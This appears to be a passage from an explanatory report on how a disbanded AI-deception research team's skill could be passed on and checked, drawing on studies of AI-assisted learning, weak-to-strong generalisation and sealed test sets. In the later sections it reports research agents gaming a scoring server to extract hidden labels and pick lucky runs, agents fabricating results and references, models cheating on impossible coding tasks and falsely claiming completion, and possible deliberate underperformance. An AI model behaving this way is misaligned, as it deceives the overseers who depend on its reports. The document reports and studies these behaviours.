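A model might help people acquire the skill by writing it out as instructions, by serving as an example for them to study, or by coaching them while they work. In each case, doing a task well with help is different from being able to do it alone afterwards. Suppose a newcomer judges 50% of old runs correctly on her own, 80% when she can ask the assistant, and 55% when she later judges a fresh set without it. Her accuracy rose by 30 percentage points while she had the assistant, but her accuracy on her own rose by only five, and some of that gain may have come from practice.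 *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) points out that much of the research on AI at work measures performance only while the AI is available.

### Instructions written from experts' replies

The usual way to turn an expert's skill into instructions is to ask the expert, as the engineers who built expert systems did. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) instead gave a model examples of what experts did.

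The examples came from real maths tutoring conversations with children in grades 1 to 5 at American schools. Each excerpt ends with a child's mistake, followed by the reply a novice tutor gave at the time and one an expert teacher wrote later. In one excerpt, the tutor asks for 6 × 9 + 2 and the child answers 99. A poor reply gives the right answer, 56, while a better one asks the child to work out 6 × 9 first.

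GPT-4o read 320 of these excerpts, as many as would fit in its prompt, and wrote down the steps the experts seemed to follow. For comparison, Cho and colleagues used three steps that an earlier team had drawn up from interviews with four expert tutors. In two of those steps, the tutor chooses a strategy and identifies the intention behind it, with ten options for each.

Cho and colleagues then recruited people online who had never tutored maths, and gave each group different guidance. Everyone saw the same three example conversations, then replied to five new mistakes. GPT-4o scored each reply from 0 to 10 for usefulness (how well it helped the child find and correct the mistake) and for caring. The expert-novice gap is the expert's score minus the novice's score for the same mistake, averaged over the two criteria.

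| Guidance for the novices | People | Estimated gap |
|---|---|---|
| Example conversations only | 99 | 0.84 |
| GPT-4o's steps, written without the excerpts | 85 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o's steps from the excerpts, limited to three | 94 | 0.46 |
| The experts' own steps | 87 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o's steps from the excerpts, with no limit | 91 | -0.09 |

The steps in the last row narrowed the gap by 0.517 points more than the experts' own steps did, a difference too large to attribute to chance. The negative figure means that these novices scored slightly higher than the experts. However, its plausible range is -0.78 to 0.61, so the result doesn't show that the novices had become as good as the experts.

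Most of the gain was in caring, where GPT-4o's steps scored 0.818 points higher than the experts' steps. The gain in usefulness was not significant and, because the overall figure averages the two, can have been only about 0.2 points. GPT-4o's steps began with acknowledging the child's effort and ended with encouragement, while the experts' steps included encouragement only as one option in a long list. About 60% of replies from novices given GPT-4o's steps opened with a phrase like "Great job" or "Good try", compared with about 40% when GPT-4o had written the steps without seeing the excerpts.

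This probably doesn't count as recovering knowledge the experts couldn't express. Advice to praise a child's effort is easy to put into words, and many people have done so. In a related experiment, GPT-4o wrote the replies itself, following various kinds of guidance. Replies based on general tutoring tips from two college websites scored about the same overall as replies based on the steps from the excerpts, and one set of tips led to higher scores for caring. The steps from the excerpts led to scores 0.4 to 0.6 points higher for usefulness. So the excerpts seem to have contained something specific to teaching maths, but the novices did not clearly learn more of it from GPT-4o than from the experts' own account.

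The form of the guidance may also have mattered. GPT-4o's advantage disappeared when its guidance had to fit the experts' three-step format. Novices may find it easier to follow eight short instructions than to choose among twenty options.

The scores are also open to question because the same model wrote the steps and marked the replies. Cho and colleagues got similar results when they used Grok as the marker. Eight people with tutoring experience also rated 40 of the replies. Their rankings agreed fairly well with GPT-4o's overall (a correlation of 0.71) and for caring (0.79), but less well for usefulness (0.54), which is closer to a tutor's purpose. Nobody measured whether any child learned more. GPT-4o also rated its own replies, written with these steps, 0.675 points above the experts' replies. Either GPT-4o is a better tutor than the experts, or the scale gives higher scores for something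 the experts had reason to leave out.

The novices wrote their replies soon after reading the steps, so the experiment doesn't show what they would remember a month later. Replying to a child's mistake in school maths is also a much smaller task than deciding whether an experiment has failed. The study is still good evidence that a model can turn a few hundred examples into guidance that changes how beginners behave, but the model must be reasonably capable. Claude 3 Haiku, an older and weaker model, produced steps that led to worse replies than the experts' own.

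The most useful lesson for the deception team may be that records should pair a weak response with a strong one to the same situation, as each tutoring excerpt did. Ordinary logs rarely contain such pairs, but the team could create them before it disbanded by asking a new recruit and an experienced member to write down, separately, what they would do next in each of 300 old runs.

### Studying how AlphaZero plays

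Written instructions can't pass on anything that neither the expert nor the model can put into words. Chess players have long learned another way, by studying the moves of stronger players. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, plays chess better than any human and learned entirely by playing against itself. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched AlphaZero's internal workings for ideas that people did not already use, then tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

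They defined a concept as a unit of knowledge that one player can pass to another and that helps with a task. Their method had six steps:

1. *Find instructive positions.* They compared two versions of AlphaZero, one strong enough to take about 68% of the points against the other, and kept the positions where the two preferred different moves. AlphaZero presumably learned the ideas behind such moves late in its training.
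2. *Contrast good plans with worse ones.* AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring sequences of moves and replies. For each position, the researchers took the sequence it preferred and several that it had rated lower, and recorded the network's internal numbers along each.
3. *Extract a direction.* They searched for a list of multipliers, one for each internal number, that gave the preferred sequence a higher total than the others at every step. They favoured lists in which most of the multipliers were zero.
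4. *Keep what another program can learn.* They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in positions showing the concept, trained it on some of those positions and tested it on the rest. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.
5. *Keep what is new to people.* They checked whether patterns from AlphaZero's games could account for a concept better than patterns from human games, and dropped the concept if not. This removed 27.1% of what was left.
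6. *Make puzzles.* For each surviving concept, they chose positions that showed it clearly, with AlphaZero's move as the solution.

A toy network with three internal numbers shows how the third step works. Suppose the preferred plan in one comparison gives (2, 5, 1) and the worse plan gives (2, 3, 4). Two simple explanations are that AlphaZero prefers plans with a high second number or that it prefers plans with a low third number. In another comparison, the preferred plan gives (1, 4, 6) and the worse one gives (3, 1, 2). Only the first explanation fits both comparisons. The layer that Schut and colleagues mainly used has 16,384 numbers, so many directions can fit by accident. The later filters are meant to remove them, and on the reported rates they would leave about 17 of every 1,000 concepts.

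Each grandmaster studied three or four concepts. They first tried four puzzles for each concept without help. Then they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred line of play and some alternatives, but no explanation in words. Finally, they tried four new puzzles for each concept, again without help.

All four players' scores improved, from 0% to 42%, 33% to 58%, 25% to 42% and 38% to 44%. Based on the number of puzzles each saw, their combined total rose from 13 correct answers out of 52 before the lesson to 24 out of 52 after it.

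In one of the first puzzles, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero took two moves to reach the same square, first sending the bishop further forward to draw an enemy pawn into attacking it, then retreating. The pawn's advance weakened the enemy king's defences enough to make a later queen sacrifice work. After seeing this, the grandmaster called the move "clever" and could explain the weakness it provoked. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on that concept before the lesson and two of the four new ones after it.

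This is a test of learning, since the players had no help with the final puzzles. But the study had only four players, 52 puzzles and no comparison group, and the later puzzles may have been easier. Players who had studied a random selection of AlphaZero's games might have improved as much, just by getting used to its style. Schut and colleagues made that comparison only with the program they trained, which learned a concept much faster from positions chosen to show it than from random ones. Nobody tested the grandmasters again weeks later.

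Learning was also uneven. On a concept about valuing space over material, one grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the lesson but not in another puzzle afterwards. Players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments on the final puzzles but chose a different one, so the scores may understate how much they had noticed.

AlphaZero had learned chess by playing it, just as the laboratories that taught others to build lasers had built lasers themselves. GPT-4o, however, had learned about tutoring only from text. The grandmasters were also unusual pupils, because they already knew enough chess to see the purpose of a plan from a few moves. The deception team's successors, by contrast, might examine a stopped run without knowing what to look for.

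Even so, part of the method could be useful to them. They would want ideas that the old team had and newcomers lack, rather than ideas that no human had ever had. If the team had trained a model on its records, its successors could compare that model with the same model before the training, and study the runs on which the two disagreed. This comparison needs only the models' answers, whereas extracting a concept needs access to their internal numbers, which companies don't offer for most of their best models. It was also reasonable to count AlphaZero's chess moves as correct because it plays so much better than people, but there is no similar reason to assume that a model trained on one team's decisions is right.

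### Customer support with and without the assistant

The tutors and grandmasters studied before trying the task. Employees more often get advice while they work, and the best evidence on this comes from customer support. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, followed 5,172 support workers as their company gradually introduced an AI assistant that recommended what to tell customers. The assistant raised the number of problems they resolved per hour by 15% on average.

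Less experienced and less skilled agents became faster and better. The most experienced and skilled agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly. In the first version of the study, from April 2023, Brynjolfsson and colleagues put the gain for novices and low-skilled workers at 34%. They also found some evidence that the assistant was spreading the best agents' practices to everyone else.

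If so, the assistant did something close to what the deception team would want. It picked up skill from experts and passed it on to less skilled people, without anyone having to write it down. But the conditions were favourable, because support agents handle many similar problems and soon find out whether they have solved one, and the experts were still working at the company.

When the assistant failed for technical reasons, the agents were still more productive than they had been before the company introduced it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat this as evidence of lasting learning. But people also improve with ordinary practice, so any comparison with their earlier work has to allow for that. And because the outages were short, they show that the skill lasted for a while without the tool, but not that it would last for years.

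### Novices in a biology laboratory

Advice on a screen may be less helpful when the work is physical. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 people with little laboratory experience. One group could use language models from mid-2025, and the other could use the internet but not language models. Both groups averaged less than 5 on a 30-point measure of laboratory experience.

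On the trial's main measure, 5.2% of the group with language models succeeded, compared with 6.6% of the other group, or about four people against five. The trial therefore found no sign that the models helped novices succeed overall, but with so few successes it could easily have missed a modest benefit. When the researchers pooled the individual tasks, they estimated that access to the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but this estimate is too uncertain to rule out no effect.

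Results are very different for work done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to language models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The computer and laboratory tasks differed in other ways too, so the contrast doesn't prove that manual skill was the obstacle in the laboratory. But it is what we would expect if somatic tacit knowledge is hard to pass on in text. A person following written advice has to recognise when something looks wrong and describe it before a model can help.

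The deception team did nearly all of its work on computers, so the second result is probably the better guide for its successors. However, the novices in that study had access to the models while they answered, so their accuracy is little evidence of how much biology they knew without them.

### Whether help slows learning

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, measured both the work people did with AI help and what they learned from it. They recruited 52 programmers, most of them experienced, to learn Trio, a software library that lets a program do several things at once. None of them had used it before. The programmers had up to 35 minutes for two short tasks and were told to finish as quickly as they could. Half could consult an assistant based on GPT-4o, which could see their code and write a complete solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz on the library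 without AI.

Everyone with the assistant finished both tasks, while four of the 26 people without it ran out of time on the second. The people with the assistant were only about two minutes faster on average, which could be chance. But they learned less, averaging 50% on the quiz compared with 67% for those who worked alone, according to Anthropic's summary of the study.

The largest difference was on questions about finding faults in code. People who worked alone had to fix more errors, and Shen and Tamkin think this is how they learned. That should concern anyone who expects people to supervise AI agents, because a supervisor mostly needs to recognise when something has gone wrong. The builders of the TEA laser also learned a good deal from failures, in their case lasers that didn't work.

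The way people used the assistant seems to have mattered a great deal. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the people who had the assistant into six groups:

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
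| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began with a question or two, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly asked it to fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged about 69%, roughly the same as those who had no assistant. Asking for explanations may therefore have protected their learning. But these groups are tiny, and people chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked how the code worked might have learned more anyway.

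The quiz also came straight after the two short tasks, so it didn't measure what people remembered later. The instruction to finish quickly may have encouraged people to hand the coding over to the AI. Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be greater with AI agents, because people need to think less about what to ask, but their experiment tested only a chat assistant.

Other studies have found mixed results on whether AI helps or harms learning, and much of the difference seems to come from what the AI does for the learner. *The generative paradox* (2026) describes a field experiment in which unrestricted access to AI improved students' maths while they had it, but left them worse at the subject without it. A version that teachers helped design, with limits on what it would give away, largely avoided this loss. In another study, a carefully designed AI tutor produced large learning gains in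 university physics.

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* reports a more positive result for ordinary access. Students with AI learned more in the same amount of time and still did better on tests without it a week later. Some of the difference from Shen and Tamkin's result may arise because people studying for a test have a reason to try to understand the answer, unlike people paid a flat fee to finish quickly, but nobody has tested this explanation directly.

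Beginners may also find it harder to learn from a model's finished work. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* cites a study of patent lawyers in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later, unassisted work of senior lawyers but not of junior ones. Novices gained most in the customer-support study, but its headline result was about work done with the assistant on. A beginner can gain a great deal from following good advice without knowing why it is good, while a senior lawyer may be able to notice things in a draft that she would have missed. If this explanation is right, the people who most need a vanished team's skill would be the least able to learn it just by watching a model work.

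### Practising on the old team's runs

The deception team's successors could set up their assistant so that they had to think before it helped. A newcomer would see an old run as it stood when the team made its decision. She would write down whether she would stop it and why before seeing what the team did and how the model explained it. At 20 runs a day, she could work through 1,000 of the 5,000 runs in ten weeks. The successors could set aside another 500 to test her without the model.

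Some evidence supports making people commit to their own answer first. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) reports that in two problem-solving studies, people who kept thinking for themselves while using AI later did better without it, although the studies could not show that the independent thinking was the cause.

This practice would work best where the records show both the decision and what followed. The newcomer can compare her judgement with the result if the team let a run finish, but if the team stopped it, she can only find out whether she agrees with them. The model's explanation may also be wrong, and a newcomer would struggle to notice. She could ask it about several similar runs to see whether its reasons stayed consistent, but a model applying a mistaken rule could also give consistent reasons.

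It would help to have some newcomers practise with the records alone. If they did as well on the test as those who also had the model's explanations, the records would be enough, and the successors could use almost any model, or none. If the explanations helped, that would be a reason to pay to keep the old model running.

None of these experiments covers skills that a group exercises together. The tutors, programmers and grandmasters all worked alone, and a support agent mostly deals with one customer at a time. Members of the deception team argued with one another to decide whether a misleading answer counted as deception. Newcomers could read the transcripts of those arguments and ask a model to play a sceptical colleague, but they would probably learn more by arguing with one another about new cases.

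The successors would also be tempted to skip the practice, especially if they were restarting the field in a hurry. An assistant that gives good answers makes it easy to put off learning, and nobody would notice what the successors hadn't learned until the assistant failed or was used on a kind of model that the old team had never studied. The support company found out what its staff could do alone only because its software sometimes broke. The successors could switch their assistant off for one day a week and compare the decisions they made that day with those they made on other days.

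## Checking a model's skill when no expert is left

If the deception team's successors switched off their assistant one day a week, they could find out how much they relied on it, but not whether its advice was good. Members of the old team could have told them, but newcomers who can't yet judge an experiment have no obvious way to judge a model's opinion of one. To draw on the model's skill at all, they also have to ask the right questions about work they don't yet understand.

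### Weapons designers and their inherited codes

Nuclear weapons designers have long worried about a similar problem. They depend on large simulation programs called codes. MacKenzie and Spinardi thought the world could lose the designers' tacit knowledge, which would leave the bomb partly uninvented. That knowledge includes a feel for which parts of a code to trust. Designers told MacKenzie and Spinardi that even modern codes left out major pieces of physics, and one said that a code sometimes gave the right answer without anyone knowing why.

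Weapons designers checked their computer codes against nuclear tests. They didn't use a new code until it had reproduced the results of earlier tests, and they considered a prediction pretty good if the explosion came within 25% of it. In 1958 the United States began a voluntary pause in testing, so for three years there were no explosions to show that a code was wrong. Designers who remembered the pause said that people came to rely on the codes more and believe them more, especially as senior staff left. One recalled that "young folks really believe them if the old timers have left". That confidence collapsed after the pause, when a test showed that the laboratories had badly underestimated how ageing would affect many of their weapons.

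The United States stopped testing again in 1992. The MIT Press Reader's *Virtual Nuclear Weapons Design and the Blur of Reality* quotes a Los Alamos designer on his "fear" of young colleagues who use the codes well but know too little about how they work. He said that the older designers had all written a code from scratch, unlike the younger generation. The sociologist Benjamin Sims found that younger designers were well aware of the danger. That is somewhat reassuring, but designers who know that a code can mislead them may still not know where it does.

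Designers at Livermore now give other reasons for confidence, according to the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works*. Their codes agree with experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion, and the designers largely agree with one another. Their agreement is weaker evidence if they all learned from the same codes, because they may share the same mistakes.

Like weapons designers who inherit a code, the successors could easily run the assistant but would not have built it. Their position would be worse than the designers', because nobody can read a model's weights line by line as a designer can read a code. The AI systems they wanted to test would also have changed a great deal since the old team studied them, while the physics of an explosion stays the same.

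### What newcomers can still test

How much this matters depends on whether newcomers can test the work themselves. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute, distinguishes crisp tasks from fuzzy ones. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem, has clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on the answer. Fuzzy tasks lack clear criteria, but some are still easy to judge. People recognise a picture of a bus at once, for example, even though it is hard to specify exactly what makes it one. The difficult cases are fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong.

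The examples in this table run roughly from the easiest to check to the hardest:

| Task | What a newcomer could check | When |
|---|---|---|
| Building a TEA laser | Whether it fires | At once |
| Predicting a training run | The final loss or reward | When the run ends |
| Reducing a known failure, such as sycophancy | Scores on existing benchmarks | Within hours |
| Designing a test for a new kind of deception | Whether other evidence agrees with the test | Perhaps after months, and people may still disagree |
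| Deciding that a new model is safe | Whether it causes harm | After release, when it may be too late |

For the tasks near the top, the successors hardly need to know whether a model has the old team's skill, because they can try its advice and check the results. AI safety has more tasks of this kind than one might expect. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a blog post by Chen, Wen and Kirchner about their study of ten failures, points out that progress in alignment is hard to measure as a whole, but public benchmarks already exist for many particular failures.

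There is no quick way to test whether a new model is safe, because nobody can responsibly put an advanced model in a position to do serious harm and wait to see whether it does. Researchers therefore study substitutes, such as honesty tests or weaker models, and have to judge how much they can infer from the results about the model they care about. In most sciences, later work exposes wrong judgements. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, but the field abandoned the idea after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. A mistaken belief that an AI system is safe, however, might become apparent only after the system's release.

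Tasks that look easy to score can also require judgment. A program can try thousands of prompts to provoke bad behaviour from a model and count the successes. But somebody must decide which behaviour to look for, how to set up the situation and how to interpret an ambiguous reply. The successors could check the count without knowing whether those decisions were sensible.

### A weak supervisor and a strong student

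In 2023, Burns and colleagues proposed a laboratory version of the problem people face when supervising AI systems more capable than they are. They trained a weak model on a task, used its answers to train a stronger model, and checked whether the stronger model outperformed the weak one. According to *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), their main result was that a GPT-4-level model supervised only by a GPT-2-level model closed a substantial part of the performance gap between the two. This effect is called weak-to-strong generalisation.

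The usual measure is the *performance gap recovered*:

(student's score − supervisor's score) / (ceiling − supervisor's score).

The ceiling is the score the strong model reaches when it trains on correct answers instead. If the supervisor scores 60, the ceiling is 90 and the student scores 81, the student has recovered (81 − 60) / (90 − 60) = 0.7 of the gap. This fraction is 0 if the student only equals its supervisor and 1 if it reaches the ceiling.

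A student can do better than the answers it learns from. One explanation is that it already knows much of what it needs from its earlier training, and the supervisor's answers mainly indicate which task it should do. Suppose the successors label 1,000 answers as deceptive or honest and get 100 wrong through random slips. A simple rule may fit the other 900 labels, but no simple rule fits the slips, so a capable student may learn the rule and ignore the slips. If the successors instead mislabel every polite evasion as deceptive, the student will probably learn that error, because it also follows a simple rule.

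Recent theory supports this distinction. *Trust Functions* (2026) reports that students generally still fall short of models trained on correct answers, and cites work that attributes this partly to the supervisor's systematic mistakes. The student inherits these mistakes unless the structure of the data makes it possible to correct them. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) analysed a simplified mathematical model in which the student improves only if pretraining has given it a good enough starting point, and stops improving at a level set by the supervisor's bias.

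Theorists disagree about whether pretraining is essential, perhaps because they study such different models. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) cites a 2025 proof by Medvedev and colleagues that the effect can occur in random feature networks, which keep some of their weights random. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism* finds that a student can beat its supervisor at a simple kind of curve fitting when the two have the same capacity. But in one of its two cases, this happens only if the number of labelled examples falls within a certain range, so the successors could make a student worse by giving it more of their labels.

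These experiments differ from the successors' situation in two important ways. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) explains that the weak supervisor first trains on correct answers. The successors have had no such training, unless they have practised on the old team's records. The ceiling also requires correct answers, so the successors could calculate how often they agree with the student, but not the performance gap recovered. The paper also tests reward models, which predict which of two answers people prefer, and warns that improvement on familiar data can fail to carry over when preferences change. Without correct answers for the new data, the successors might not notice this failure.

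### Agents that nearly closed the gap

Automated research has made substantial progress on this problem. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an April 2026 post from Anthropic, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave it to nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6. The supervisor model had 0.5 billion weights and the student had 4 billion. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred. Two of the researchers spent seven days adjusting four published methods and recovered at most 0.23 of the gap. The agents recovered 0.97 in five days, after 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000.

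The best method also worked on two new tasks, checking mathematics and code. Another method worked on mathematics but not on code, because it relied on the student's first guesses, which were much worse for code. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the improvement was only half a point, too small to distinguish from noise.

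The agents never saw the correct labels while searching for these methods, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked to a server that held those labels, and it returned the share of the gap recovered. The search therefore depended on correct answers, even though the resulting methods use only the weak supervisor's labels. The successors would have no such server for the judgements they most needed to check. They could borrow a method that had worked on chatbot preferences, but they would have to guess whether it also worked on deception.

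The agents also exploited the server. An agent could change its answer to a single question, resubmit and learn the correct label from whether the score rose. Some agents trained many versions of a model and kept the one that happened to score highest. On the coding task, agents ran the programs they were supposed to assess, and so no longer needed the supervisor or the student. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks. Limiting submissions helped only when agents were allowed as few as about ten in hundreds of hours of work. Wen and colleagues concluded that people should test agents' methods on data not used in the search.

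### Poor answers and fluent ones

When an archived model gives a poor answer, the successors may not be able to tell whether it lacks the skill or they asked badly. Experts have the same trouble. Wen and colleagues suspect that their trial on Claude Sonnet 4 disappointed because of "an elicitation failure on our part" rather than a flaw in the method. They had asked the model to choose between A and B immediately, without letting it reason first. The forecasting tests described earlier also showed that a model can fail one form of a question and pass another.

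A model's results as an agent also depend heavily on chance. *ResearchGym* (2026) reports that on one task an agent's best run out of three scored 80.4, while the average was 30.75, so the other two runs must have averaged about 6. Someone who tried the agent once would most likely have concluded that it could not do the task. A model might also deliberately perform below its ability, and a poor answer alone would not reveal that.

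Asking the model several times, in several ways, and keeping the best answer works when people can tell which answer is best. With a laser, anyone can see which version fires. But to choose the best of three proposed tests for deception, the successors would need much of the judgement they were hoping to get from the model. Without it, they might choose the most convincing proposal rather than the best one.

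Convincing work can be wrong or invented. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three commercial agents carry out whole research projects and write papers about them. When reviewers saw only the manuscripts, the best agent's papers scored about as well as the average human submission to a leading machine-learning conference in 2025. Scores fell sharply when the review also covered the code and results. Zhang and colleagues found fabricated results, experiments too small to support their conclusions, and papers that did not match what the agent had done. The rates varied widely between agents. For OpenAI's Codex, 5% of papers disagreed with the underlying files, compared with 77% for Kimi Code. The rates of fabricated references were 8% and 72%, respectively.

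Newcomers can do this kind of checking without the old team's judgement. If the assistant's answer is that the team distrusted run 3,112 because of a comment in a meeting, they can look up both the run and the meeting. They could also ask why the team stopped a run that never existed. A fluent explanation would be a clear warning that the assistant invents reasons, probably for some real runs too. Developers already use impossible tasks in a similar way. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* cites tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on impossible coding tasks 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples.

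Such checks catch invented facts, but not bad judgement about real ones. Kirgis and colleagues' agents ran real experiments, but the original authors still rejected the agents' papers. Training a model on people's approval may make such errors harder to find, because it doesn't discourage mistakes that people don't notice. An AI may also make mistakes that reviewers don't think to look for. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* gives the example of an agent that saves a test for hidden scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which could reveal to the tested model that it is being tested.

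The successors might ask several models and trust the answer the models agreed on. If three models each missed a certain kind of fault 20% of the time, independently of one another, all three would miss it only 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of the time. But if all three had learned the same blind spot from the same records, they would all miss it together 20% of the time. The successors would see the same agreement in both cases. Livermore's designers might similarly agree because they all use the same codes.

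### Experiments sealed before the team leaves

Most of these difficulties come from the lack of correct answers, but the old team could leave some behind. Before disbanding, it could set aside finished but unpublished experiments and keep them out of every model's training data. Its successors could later give a model the information the team had at the start of each experiment, then compare the model's predictions and decisions with what happened. The successors could also take the test themselves. Nobody seems to have tried this as a way to preserve a team's skill.

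The nearest published suggestions are in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. It proposes giving agents the notes, code and other logs of a finished project and measuring how well they continue the work compared with people. It also proposes asking non-experts to use agents' help to solve research problems whose solutions appeared after the model's training. Both are ways to study today's agents while experts are still available, but they could work just as well with answers that experts had left behind.

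For each experiment, the team would prepare an open file and a sealed one. The open file would contain the question, the available background and the results up to a decision. The sealed file would contain what the team did, why, what happened next and whether the team believed the result. To include decisions as well as outcomes, the team could add several hundred cases in which somebody stopped or continued a run.

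Team members would also have to take the test. For each experiment, those who had not worked on it would write down their predictions and decisions before seeing the sealed file, and their scores would show how well an experienced colleague could be expected to do. Suppose that on 200 decisions to stop or continue a run, a general model agrees with the team 62% of the time, experienced colleagues agree 82% of the time, and a model trained on the team's records agrees 75% of the time. By analogy with the performance gap recovered, the trained model has recovered (75 − 62) / (82 − 62) = 0.65 of the difference between the general model and the colleagues. Without the colleagues' scores, the successors might think 75% was a poor result, because they wouldn't know that experienced colleagues agreed only 82% of the time.

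With 200 decisions, chance could move the 75% by about six percentage points in either direction. Skill at steering whole projects would be much harder to test. If the team had completed only twenty projects and sealed five, a model that made good choices in four of the five would not be clearly better than one that made good choices in three. Sealing five would also remove a quarter of the examples a model could use to learn how to steer a project.

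To keep the answers secret, the team would have to avoid using its AI assistant on the sealed experiments, or at least keep those conversations out of the assistant's memory and training data. An outside organisation could hold the answers and score each set only once, since Wen and colleagues' agents showed how much unlimited scoring can reveal. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) gives another reason to keep some data back. It describes one leading agent that memorised the examples that determined its score, while another used only methods that should work more generally. The memorising stopped when the instructions mentioned a separate test.

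The team could divide the experiments into several sets for its successors to open in different years. The successors could try different prompts on the first set until the model's answers improved, then score it on a set they had not opened. If many sensible prompts failed on the first set, missing skill would become a more likely explanation than bad prompting. The successors would also have to check whether anyone had published similar results in the meantime, because a newer model might have been trained on them.

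A good score would show that a model could make many of the team's judgements on cases it had not seen, and a newcomer's score without the model would show how much of the skill that person had learned. But the team chose the experiments, so the test would give little evidence of whether a model could choose a good question. Including experiments that the team had planned and then dropped would help a little, if the sealed file recorded why they were dropped.

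A model scored on its agreement with the team could also do well by repeating the team's mistakes, such as a shared but false belief that a certain kind of answer was a sign of deception. The successors should therefore score the model's predictions of what happened separately from its agreement with the team's opinions. The most informative cases would be those in which the result surprised the team, since a model that only imitated the team would get them wrong.

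The test's greatest weakness is that every sealed experiment would involve AI systems the old team could study, while the successors would want to use the skill on later ones. Weapons designers had a similar problem with computer codes that had reproduced the results of all earlier tests. One designer told MacKenzie and Spinardi that several different models could explain the same data, and that any of them "could be completely wrong for some other set of circumstances".

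The successors could partly make up for this by creating new cases with known answers. They could train a current model to deceive its users in a particular way, then ask colleagues who did not know the method to find the deception with the assistant's help. Success would show the assistant was still useful on a modern system, whether or not its skill came from the old team. But deliberately trained deception might be easier to find than deception that arose by accident, and the successors would have to judge for themselves how similar the two were.
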